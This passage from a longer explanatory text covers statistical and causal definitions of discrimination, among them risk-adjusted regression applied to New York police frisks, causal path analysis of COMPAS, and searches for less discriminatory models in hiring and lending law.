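P\*(r) = ½ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = r) + P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, R = r)].

The unexplained part is whatever remains of the total difference.

For the ability test, P\* is 80% for certificate holders and zero for everyone else. Certificate holders make up 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so the explained part is 0.8 × 25 = 20 percentage points, which is the entire difference. Under the diploma rule, P\* is 50% with or without a certificate. Group A's larger share of certificate holders adds 12.5 points and its smaller share of other applicants subtracts 12.5, so the explained part is zero.

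The rule that selects only people who earned their certificate with distinction falls in between. It selects a third of certificate holders in group A and a fifth of those in group B.

| Rule | Total difference (points) | Explained by the certificate | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Diploma rule | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Distinction rule | 15 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

The figures for the distinction rule depend on averaging the two groups' rates. With group A's rate alone, the certificate would explain 8.3 points, and with group B's rate alone it would explain 5. The unexplained part can be zero even when conditional parity fails, because an advantage for group A among certificate holders can cancel out an advantage for group B among other applicants.

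Kamiran and colleagues wanted developers to remove only the unexplained part. If a developer removed the whole disparity from the ability test, the employer would have to treat certificate holders in the two groups differently. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) later proposed a similar division in *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*. They would exempt only the discrimination that a business's critical features account for.

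### A proposed standard for European courts

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using a version of conditional parity as evidence in EU discrimination cases. In these cases, the claimant must show that a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage before the employer has to offer an objective justification. EU law does not set a statistical test for this, but Wachter and colleagues found that judges had often asked whether the protected group made up most of the people a rule harmed and only a minority of those it benefited.

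That test works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but gives small minorities little protection. Suppose a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black employees adopts a policy that harms all 10 Black employees. If it also harms 10 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, and the company passes. To satisfy demographic parity, the policy would have to harm all 100 white employees too. Similarly, a ban on beards in Britain would exclude practising Sikh men, but Sikhs would be only about 2% of the men excluded, because about 37% of British men have facial hair and fewer than 1% are Sikh.

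Wachter and colleagues prefer a measure they call conditional demographic disparity. Among people with the same legitimate characteristics, an analyst compares the protected group's share of those selected with its share of those rejected. There is a disparity if its share of the rejected is larger. Among certificate holders, group B makes up 40% of those selected and 40% of those rejected under the ability test, but 31% of those selected and 50% of those rejected under the diploma rule.

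They illustrate the measure with a famous study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. But women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Public data for six of the departments show the pattern:

| Department | Women as a share of those admitted | Women as a share of those rejected |
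|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six together | 32% | 46% |
| Average, weighted by number of applicants | 42% | 40% |

When the departments are combined, women make up a much larger share of rejected applicants than of admitted ones. Within departments, the differences are smaller and go both ways, and their weighted average slightly favours women.

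Wachter and colleagues would report these percentages without setting a passing threshold. They think courts should decide how large a disparity is too large and which characteristics it is reasonable to hold constant. They want developers to produce the figures routinely, partly because individual claimants can rarely afford to.

A court that followed this proposal would have to be careful about when it holds a characteristic constant. If it does so when deciding whether there is a disparity at all, the employer may never have to justify using that characteristic. At Berkeley, comparing applicants within departments removes the apparent disadvantage to women, so the university would not have to explain why the departments women preferred had so few places, though it might have had a good reason.

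### Comparing people with the same chance of success

Researchers often study discrimination using regression, a statistical method that can compare people while holding many characteristics constant. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, identify two ways this can go wrong. If the analyst leaves out something relevant, such as loan applicants' payment history, a legitimate difference can look like discrimination, which is called omitted-variable bias. Discrimination can also disappear from the results if the analyst includes something irrelevant that differs between groups, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias.

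Ayres's example was *Griggs*, where holding diplomas constant would probably have reduced the racial gap at Duke Power, even though the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself. A later version of Jung and colleagues' paper, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, expresses this mathematically. Suppose 60% of white employees and 40% of Black employees have diplomas, and a company promotes only people with diplomas, favouring those with more experience. Among employees with the same experience, the racial gap in promotion rates averages ten percentage points, but it is zero among those who also have the same diploma status.

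Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's chance of the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as repaying a loan. Call this chance μ.
2. Compare how often the groups receive a decision among people with the same μ, and hold nothing else constant.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the decision-maker knew something relevant that the data do not record.

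The first step includes race and sex, because leaving them out can make the estimates less accurate. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. The second step uses the equation

log-odds of the decision = θ + g(μ),

where g describes how decisions depend on μ, and θ is the difference between a group and the comparison group. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and log-odds are their logarithm. If θ is zero, the groups receive the decision equally often at the same estimated chance.

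In the two-group example, the data would show that certificate holders in both groups have an 80% chance of being able, that people without a certificate have no chance, and that a diploma makes no difference, so the analyst would not have to choose between the certificate and the diploma. The analyst would then compare certificate holders across the two groups and find a disparity under the diploma rule.

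The distinction rule would pass risk adjustment, although it fails conditional parity among certificate holders. In both groups, people with distinctions have a 90% chance of being able, and the employer selects all of them and nobody with a lower chance. Risk adjustment checks whether the employer applies the same standard to both groups, but not whether that standard is higher than the job requires, which was the Third Circuit's objection to the transit police's running test in *Lanning*.

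### Police searches in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. During a stop, an officer who suspects that someone has a weapon may frisk them, meaning pat down their clothing. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether an officer would find a weapon, then used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in the next two years. The estimates averaged 2.7% for white people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. The table compares the odds that police would frisk Black or Hispanic people with the odds for white people.

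| Characteristics held constant | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk | About 2.0 times | About 1.9 times |
| Estimated risk and location | About 2.0 times | About 1.6 times |

Holding everything recorded on the police forms constant removed most of the disparity. The forms included details such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some racial groups but which were poor predictors of whether anyone had a weapon. Risk adjustment uses these details only as far as they help predict weapons, and it produced a larger disparity than the one in the raw figures.

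Officers may have noticed relevant things that the forms did not record. The disparities remained even when Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They also tested risk adjustment on artificial data in which race had no direct influence on frisks but officers relied on poor indicators of risk. Risk adjustment recovered the true disparity, while the ordinary regression showed almost none.

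Frisks suit this method unusually well because their main purpose is to find weapons, and officers record whether they find any. Employers want several things from their staff and often use supervisors' ratings to measure how well staff provide them, so any bias in the ratings would carry over into the estimated chances.

Even with a good outcome measure, risk adjustment may not give a single answer. Low-risk Hispanic people were more likely to be frisked than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true among high-risk people. Whether one group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across levels of risk, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule that determines how to do this.

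### Permitted and forbidden causal paths

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, define legitimate differences by their causes. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. A protected attribute can be connected to a prediction by three kinds of path:

- A direct path runs straight from the attribute to the prediction. A model that subtracts points from women's scores has a direct effect.
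- An indirect path runs through something the attribute influences, called a mediator. If a college rejects people because of their race and a model rewards its graduates, race has an indirect effect on the model's predictions.
- A spurious path runs through something that is associated with the attribute but not caused by it, called a confounder. If one racial group is older on average and a model favours older people, the resulting difference is spurious.

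To measure these effects, imagine taking the members of group b and changing them step by step. Let W(b) be their actual mediators, such as their education, and W(a) what those mediators would have been if they had belonged to group a. Ŷ(a, W(b)) is the prediction they would receive if the model treated them as members of group a but their mediators stayed the same. Then

direct effect = P(Ŷ(a, W(b)) = 1 | A = b) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

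indirect effect = P(Ŷ(a, W(a)) = 1 | A = b) − P(Ŷ(a, W(b)) = 1 | A = b),

spurious effect = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ(a, W(a)) = 1 | A = b).

Each line begins from the probability the previous one reached, so the three effects add up to the whole difference in selection rates.

A court or legislature then decides which paths are permitted, and these form the "business-necessity set". A permitted path must have the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome, and any other path must have no effect on the prediction. If the college's exclusion of group B lowers the share who can do the job by 20 points, the model may reproduce that difference but not enlarge it. Plečko and Bareinboim note that earlier causal definitions put no limit on permitted paths.

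If the set is empty, all three effects must be zero, so the selection rates are equal and the model satisfies demographic parity. If the set contains every path, a model that makes the best use of its information satisfies predictive parity instead. This is the requirement that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group:

One definition requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same probability of the outcome Y = 1, whether they belong to group a or group b. Formally, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b) for every prediction ŷ.

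For scores, this is the same as calibration. The ability test satisfies it, because everyone it selects can do the job and nobody it rejects can. The diploma rule does not, because 60% of the people it selects from group A can do the job, compared with 40% from group B.

No model can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity when two groups' base rates differ. Under demographic parity, each prediction goes to the same share of both groups. Under predictive parity, each prediction carries the same chance of the outcome in both groups. If both held, the base rates would be equal. Plečko and Bareinboim see the two as opposite ends of a range, with most legal standards somewhere between them.

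The three-path version is too coarse for the two-group example. Suppose group membership influences who gets a certificate and who gets a diploma, and a court permits indirect paths. Under the diploma rule, the indirect effect on selection is 20 points. The indirect effect on ability is also 20 points, although it runs through the certificate. The two numbers match, so the diploma rule passes. The method allows the analyst to solve this by treating the certificate and the diploma as separate paths, but then the court has to rule on each one, and the number of paths can grow quickly as the graph becomes more detailed.

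### The causal method applied to COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim tested their method on the Broward County records. They treated age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. They imagined that a court had permitted differences due to age and sex but no others. The table shows how many percentage points each path added to the predicted or recorded reoffending rate of non-white defendants relative to white defendants, with 95% confidence intervals.

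| Path | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect, through criminal history and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS failed on the direct and indirect paths. It passed on the spurious path, where its effect was not significantly different from the effect on recorded reoffending. The researchers then built a model that removed the two forbidden effects. This model passed on all three paths and came closer to demographic parity than COMPAS, but it was less well calibrated.

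The direct effect of six points does not prove that COMPAS used race. The graph contains only five characteristics besides race. If COMPAS also relied on another characteristic that differed by race, such as employment, the direct effect would include its influence.

The finding about criminal history depends on what the imagined court permits. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reanalyzes these records, assuming that the court permitted the indirect path as well. It finds that the direct effect is still a concerning violation but the indirect effect is not.

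### Weak and strong necessity

*Mind the Gap* also considers what happens when a decision-maker turns scores into decisions. Suppose a company previously hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and it has no other information about the applicants. The most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from two percentage points to 100.

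Plečko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish two kinds of permission. Under weak business necessity, a permitted path may affect the scores as much as it affects the true outcome, but the cutoff must not change the size of that effect. Under strong business necessity, which is more favourable to the employer, the cutoff may change it by any amount.

The invented employer's four-score model shows the difference between strong and weak necessity. The average scores are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 70%, the selection rates are also 60% and 40%, so the difference is still 20 points. If it has only 500 vacancies and hires the applicants who score 90%, it selects 40% of group A and 10% of group B, a difference of 30 points. Strong necessity would allow this difference, but weak necessity would limit it to 20 points.

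To fill the same 500 vacancies within that limit, the employer could hire 350 people from group A and 150 from group B. It would have to reject 50 people in group A who have a 90% chance and hire 50 in group B who have a 70% chance. Weak necessity can therefore conflict with the ban on separate cutoffs for employment tests. The test for a high cutoff in American law is instead whether the job requires it.

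### Disagreements about the causal graph

Two experts can agree on all the data and still draw different causal graphs. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistics alone cannot distinguish between causal mechanisms, even with unlimited data. They want lawyers, social scientists and policymakers to help build the graph. But in a lawsuit, the employer and the plaintiff would each have a reason to draw it differently.

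Plečko and Bareinboim, for example, list zip codes among characteristics that race does not cause. But if landlords in a city have refused to rent to Black tenants, race has influenced where people live, and the zip code is a mediator. Under a ruling that permits spurious paths and forbids indirect ones, a lender could lawfully use zip codes if the causal graph shows them as not caused by race, but not if it shows them as a mediator.

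The method also assumes that the graph includes every common cause, although researchers can sometimes calculate a range of possible effects without that assumption. A deeper objection is that it may be impossible to define the effect of race on a decision. Jung and colleagues raise this difficulty and avoid it by comparing people with the same risk, without claiming to measure what race causes. Their approach requires less agreement about causes, but it cannot separate the effects of a discriminatory college from those of a difference in age.

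### Proxies within permitted characteristics

A permitted characteristic can still act as a proxy for a forbidden one. Suppose a lender may consider zip codes because they help predict house prices. A model could give zip codes far more weight than house prices justify because they also correlate with race. Conditional parity would not detect this if R included zip codes, since people in the same area would receive the same treatment.

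Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this problem induced discrimination, which they define as a change in the influence of a characteristic associated with the protected attribute. For example, a developer might remove race from records of biased lending and then train a model on them. If the model gives more weight to zip codes to make up for the missing information, the extra weight is induced discrimination.

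Risk adjustment and the business-necessity set also limit a permitted characteristic's influence by comparing it with an outcome, so they work only if the outcome is sound. In the example from *Mind the Gap*, the "true outcome" is whether the company's human recruiters hired someone. If those recruiters discriminated through a permitted path, the method would require the model to reproduce their discrimination exactly.

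### Small subgroups

Each characteristic an analyst holds constant divides the applicants into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible combinations, so the 2,000 applicants in the two-group example would average about two per combination, and most comparisons would be impossible.

Where comparisons are possible, many will be inconclusive. If an employer selects eight of ten men and four of ten women with the same qualifications, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. An employer could exploit this by persuading a court to hold so many characteristics constant that no disparity is statistically significant.

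An analyst with enough data for every comparison risks false alarms instead. If a fair employer's decisions were tested separately in 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level, up to about 50 would appear discriminatory by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a subgroup separately only if there was good reason to suspect discrimination before looking at the figures. Otherwise, they recommend combining the subgroups into a weighted average, as in the Berkeley example. Averaging makes false alarms less likely, but it could hide discrimination against women in one department if another favoured them.

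## Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity

A developer can use the definitions in the previous section to check a single model, but the third step of a disparate-impact claim requires comparing it with a less discriminatory alternative. When that alternative is a model, researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

### Putting the limit on accuracy

A developer who trains a model to satisfy demographic parity looks for the most accurate model with equal selection rates. To find a less discriminatory alternative, the developer swaps the goal and the limit:

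minimise |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| subject to P(Ŷ ≠ Y) ≤ e₀ + t,

where e₀ is the error rate of the employer's current model and t is the accuracy the employer may lose. If t is zero, the alternative must be at least as accurate as the current model. Under parity, the employer has to remove the whole disparity, whatever that costs in accuracy. Here it may keep any disparity that it cannot remove within the limit.

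Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) proposed methods for both problems in *Fairness Constraints*. They linked the accuracy limit to business necessity, which they believed no earlier study of fair machine learning had addressed. They read the law as allowing an employer to justify a disparity by its performance needs only if no smaller disparity would meet those needs.

Selection rates are awkward to optimise because they stay the same until someone crosses the cutoff. Zafar and colleagues therefore used a substitute:

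minimise |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ| subject to L ≤ (1 + γ)L\*.

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of these values, and dᵢ is how far person i falls above or below the cutoff. L is the model's loss, a penalty for poor predictions that training reduces, and L\* is the lowest loss without a fairness constraint. If γ is 0.05, the loss may be up to 5% above L\*.

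Zafar and colleagues minimise a quantity that is zero when both groups have the same average signed distance from the cutoff, which does not guarantee equal selection rates. If three men have distances of +1, +1 and −2, and three women have −1, −1 and +2, both averages are zero, but the model selects two men and one woman. In their data, reducing this quantity brought selection rates closer together.

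They tried the method on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. As they raised γ, the model moved some men out of the high-income class and some women into it. They also tested a version that protected every man whom the original model had placed in that class. This version lost more accuracy, and it reached the same ratio of selection rates only by placing more people of both sexes in the high-income class, so an employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use it.

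A limit on accuracy loss is only as reliable as the labels used to measure accuracy. If the labels are biased, a model that corrects for the bias will look less accurate and may exceed the limit.

### Why equally accurate models select different people

Two models that each classify 80% of people correctly can disagree about as many as 40% of people if they make mistakes on different people. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models. It arises partly because training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, so a developer who trains the same kind of model twice can get different results. Training the model on different attributes can change the results further.

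The invented employer's four-score model is expected to make 400 errors among 2,000 applicants. Suppose a second model, which uses a short work sample, is expected to make the same number.

| | Four-score model | Work-sample model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 600 | 500 |
| Selected from group B | 400 | 500 |
| Errors in group A | 200 | 200 |
| Errors in group B | 200 | 200 |

The work-sample model selects 450 able and 50 unable people from group A, and 350 able and 150 unable people from group B. It removes the disparity without losing accuracy. Removing the disparity by moving the cutoffs of the employer's four-score model would add 80 errors, so the employer needs different information about the applicants to keep the same accuracy.

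The perfect ability test has no equally accurate alternative. Only one set of decisions contains no errors, so a model that selects a different set of people is less accurate.

### What a search can guarantee

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model must be before some disparity becomes unavoidable. They measured a model's usefulness, U, as the share of able people it selects minus λ times the share of unable people it selects, where λ reflects how costly a bad hire is. If group a has the higher base rate, a model with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists if and only if U is no more than

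U\* = 1 − min(n(a)/n₊, λn(b)/n₋) × [p(a) − p(b)].

Here n(a) and n(b) are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of able and unable people, and p(a) and p(b) are the base rates. The formula takes the smaller of two losses because the employer can either reject able people from group a or hire unable people from group b.

In the two-group example, all four counts of people are 1,000. If λ is 1, then U\* = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 200 errors, or 90% accuracy, and matches the minimum number of errors under parity. A model that is 95% accurate makes 100 errors, and any equally accurate alternative has a gap of at least ten percentage points.

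Few real models come close to such a threshold, so Laufer and colleagues think firms can rarely argue that no equally accurate alternative exists. But their proof constructs the alternative from the true outcomes, which an employer does not know when people apply. They acknowledge that the theorem therefore weakens the firm's argument without giving the plaintiff a usable model.

A firm might also object that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A model has to treat everyone with the same recorded attributes alike, so balancing the selection rates is like choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total. However, a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find a model very close to the best. If plaintiffs must show a significant improvement,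 the difficulty of finding the very best model is a weak excuse.

A plaintiff could also cheat by proposing a rule that selects everyone whom the firm's old records label as able, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless for hiring because it selects all of them. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court could reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on new people, with a significantly smaller disparity. A very complex model would deserve suspicion because it may have memorised the records.

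They tested a simple search on census records. They trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, sampled up to 100 at a time, chose the model with the smallest disparity in one set of people, and checked it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100.

| Model and source of variation | Change in selection-rate gap (points) | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
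| Decision tree, different samples of records | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, different samples of records | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, different samples of records | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, different random seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |

The random forests improved on both measures, though their disparities shrank by a point or less. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the disparity was already small, the search did not significantly reduce it.

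The chosen model had the smallest disparity of the 100 in the second set of people between 30% and 73% of the time with the census data, and less than 2% of the time with the German data. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing firms for this.

### When a firm can stop

A firm can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developed a rule for deciding when another attempt is no longer worth its cost. After n models, the firm calculates

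(smallest gap so far) × [1 − ((n − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(n − 1))].

The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. Multiplying it by the smallest gap so far gives an upper limit on the expected improvement, since no model can reduce the gap below zero. The firm stops when this limit falls below the smallest improvement it considers worth paying for. The probability that the limit is ever wrong during the search is at most δ, so the firm can check it after every model.

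Suppose the best gap so far is ten points and δ is 5%. After 100 models, the firm can expect the next one to reduce the gap by no more than about 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.1 points. If the firm can assume that models with smaller gaps are no more common than models with larger ones, it can halve these limits.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three common kinds of model. The gap between the most and least discriminatory versions was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The rule typically stopped tens of models later than a firm with perfect information would have, and it did worse on the mortgage data.

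Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but each model learned from part of a sample of only 3,000 people, while lenders may have millions of records. Hays and colleagues expect that models trained on more data would cost more to train and would vary less, leaving less to gain from a search.

The guarantee covers only repeated, independent runs of the same training procedure, not a developer who learns from each attempt, collects new information or chooses a better label. Even if a firm showed a court that further retraining would be pointless, the plaintiff could still win by proposing a work-sample test.

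### Plaintiffs with less data than the firm

Under Title VII the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists, but the firm usually has the data, the computers and the model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training only small models to estimate what a large one could achieve.

Their method estimates the lowest loss that a model can achieve at each selection-rate gap. If the firm's model lies well above this curve, an alternative with the same loss and a smaller gap should exist. Under their assumptions, the curve has the form

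loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(gap),

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training records, and h is a function with three more constants. A larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A plaintiff can therefore learn the shape from small models and calculate how far the curve would drop for a model the size of the firm's.

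The formula has seven constants, so the plaintiff could in principle estimate them from seven small models. The firm would have to disclose a small sample of its training data, the size of its model and the amount of data it used. The plaintiff would also need test data, which both sides should already have from the earlier steps of the case.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 invented people with 20 attributes each. They trained models with 100 different weights on fairness, three times each, far more than the minimum of seven. The predicted curves matched the results closely, even though the data broke one of the assumptions. But several sets of constants fitted the same results, so two experts could reach different conclusions about a large model. The method also needs testing on real hiring or lending data.

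A court might not accept a curve as an alternative. Title VII requires the plaintiff to show that the employer refuses to adopt another practice, but an estimate that a better model exists doesn't provide a model the employer could adopt. Cen and colleagues suggest that the estimate could at least support a request for more access to the firm's data and model.

### What lenders do

American lenders have more experience with these searches than most employers, because regulators have regularly examined lenders for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a compliance team, and several said the work would not happen without regulators.

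Many lenders look for an alternative model when a model's disparity exceeds their internal threshold. The most common method is drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one attribute, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk. This can identify an attribute like the diploma, which adds to a disparity without helping to predict ability. The method works less well when a model has hundreds of overlapping attributes, because the others can make up for the missing one. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works. A few lenders instead train thousands of models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

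Fear of disparate-treatment claims makes the search harder. Many lenders do not let model builders see applicants' race or the results of the disparity tests. One engineer said builders would learn that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender lets builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits how many times they can run it, so that they cannot work out applicants' demographics from the results.

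Business executives usually decide whether to adopt the alternative. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change", meaning they would accept no loss of performance. One specialist said modellers would argue over a change of 0.000001 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. Another asked why a lender that tolerates a 2.5% or 5% drop in performance before retraining a model could not accept a similar drop to reduce a disparity.

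Some lenders hardly search at all. One lawyer said their firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it expected to be able to justify those models. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller institutions, and they finished their interviews before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules. Lenders did this work mainly because of examinations, so some may now do less of it.

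### How much accuracy an alternative may cost

The dispute among lenders reflects an unsettled legal question. The "equally effective" standard of *Wards Cove*, which the Office of Legal Counsel would still apply, sets t at zero. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, read the Civil Rights Act of 1991 as overturning that standard. They note that courts and regulators have also used looser phrases, such as "approximately equally effective", which would allow t slightly above zero.

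The federal housing department has changed its position more than once. In 2013 it declined to require that an alternative be equally effective. Under its 2020 rule, defendants did not have to accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 the department said that some additional cost would not by itself rule out an alternative, as Hays and colleagues recount.

The smallest selection-rate gap the invented employer can reach depends heavily on t. Each percentage point of accuracy equals 20 errors among its 2,000 applicants. The table gives the smallest gap the employer can reach by changing decisions based on the ability test or on the four-score model.

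| Accuracy the employer must be willing to lose | Ability test | Four-score model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1 point | 18 points | 15 points |
| 2 points | 16 points | 10 points |
| 4 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| 10 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The same allowance removes more of the disparity when the predictions are weaker. The figures show how much accuracy would be lost, but the method isn't lawful because the employer would have to use a different cutoff for each group. If the employer could switch to the work-sample model, it would remove the whole disparity even with t at zero.

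Gillis and colleagues summarise emerging evidence that lenders use several rules of thumb. Some accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model. Others accept one that performs better than an earlier version of their model. If the invented employer's previous model was 76% accurate and the four-score model is 80% accurate, the second rule sets t at four points.

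Other lenders accept any alternative within the current model's margin of error. A model that is 80% accurate on 2,000 people has a margin of about 1.8 points either way, but on 200,000 people the margin is less than 0.2 points. A lender could therefore rule out almost every alternative by testing its model on more people, even though each mistake would cost the same.

Lenders have a reason to resist any allowance for lower accuracy. At a bank that makes a million lending decisions a year, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more mistakes, and some of those will be loans that default. But if no loss of accuracy is allowed, the bank can reject a model that would greatly reduce a disparity just because it makes one more mistake in a million decisions.

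A court could instead weigh the accuracy lost against the disparity removed, much as European courts weigh a practice's benefits against its harm. Gillis and colleagues explored this approach as a way to read consumer-protection law, which forbids "unfair" practices whose harm outweighs their benefits. On each of three data sets, they trained many models, discarded the less accurate ones and compared the 250 to 464 that remained. On the census data, a one-point limit on lost accuracy would allow a model that reduced the disparity by only 0.75 points. On the German credit data, the same limit would exclude models that nearly eliminated the disparity but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. Weighing the two could reverse both results, depending on how many points of disparity a court considers worth one point of accuracy.
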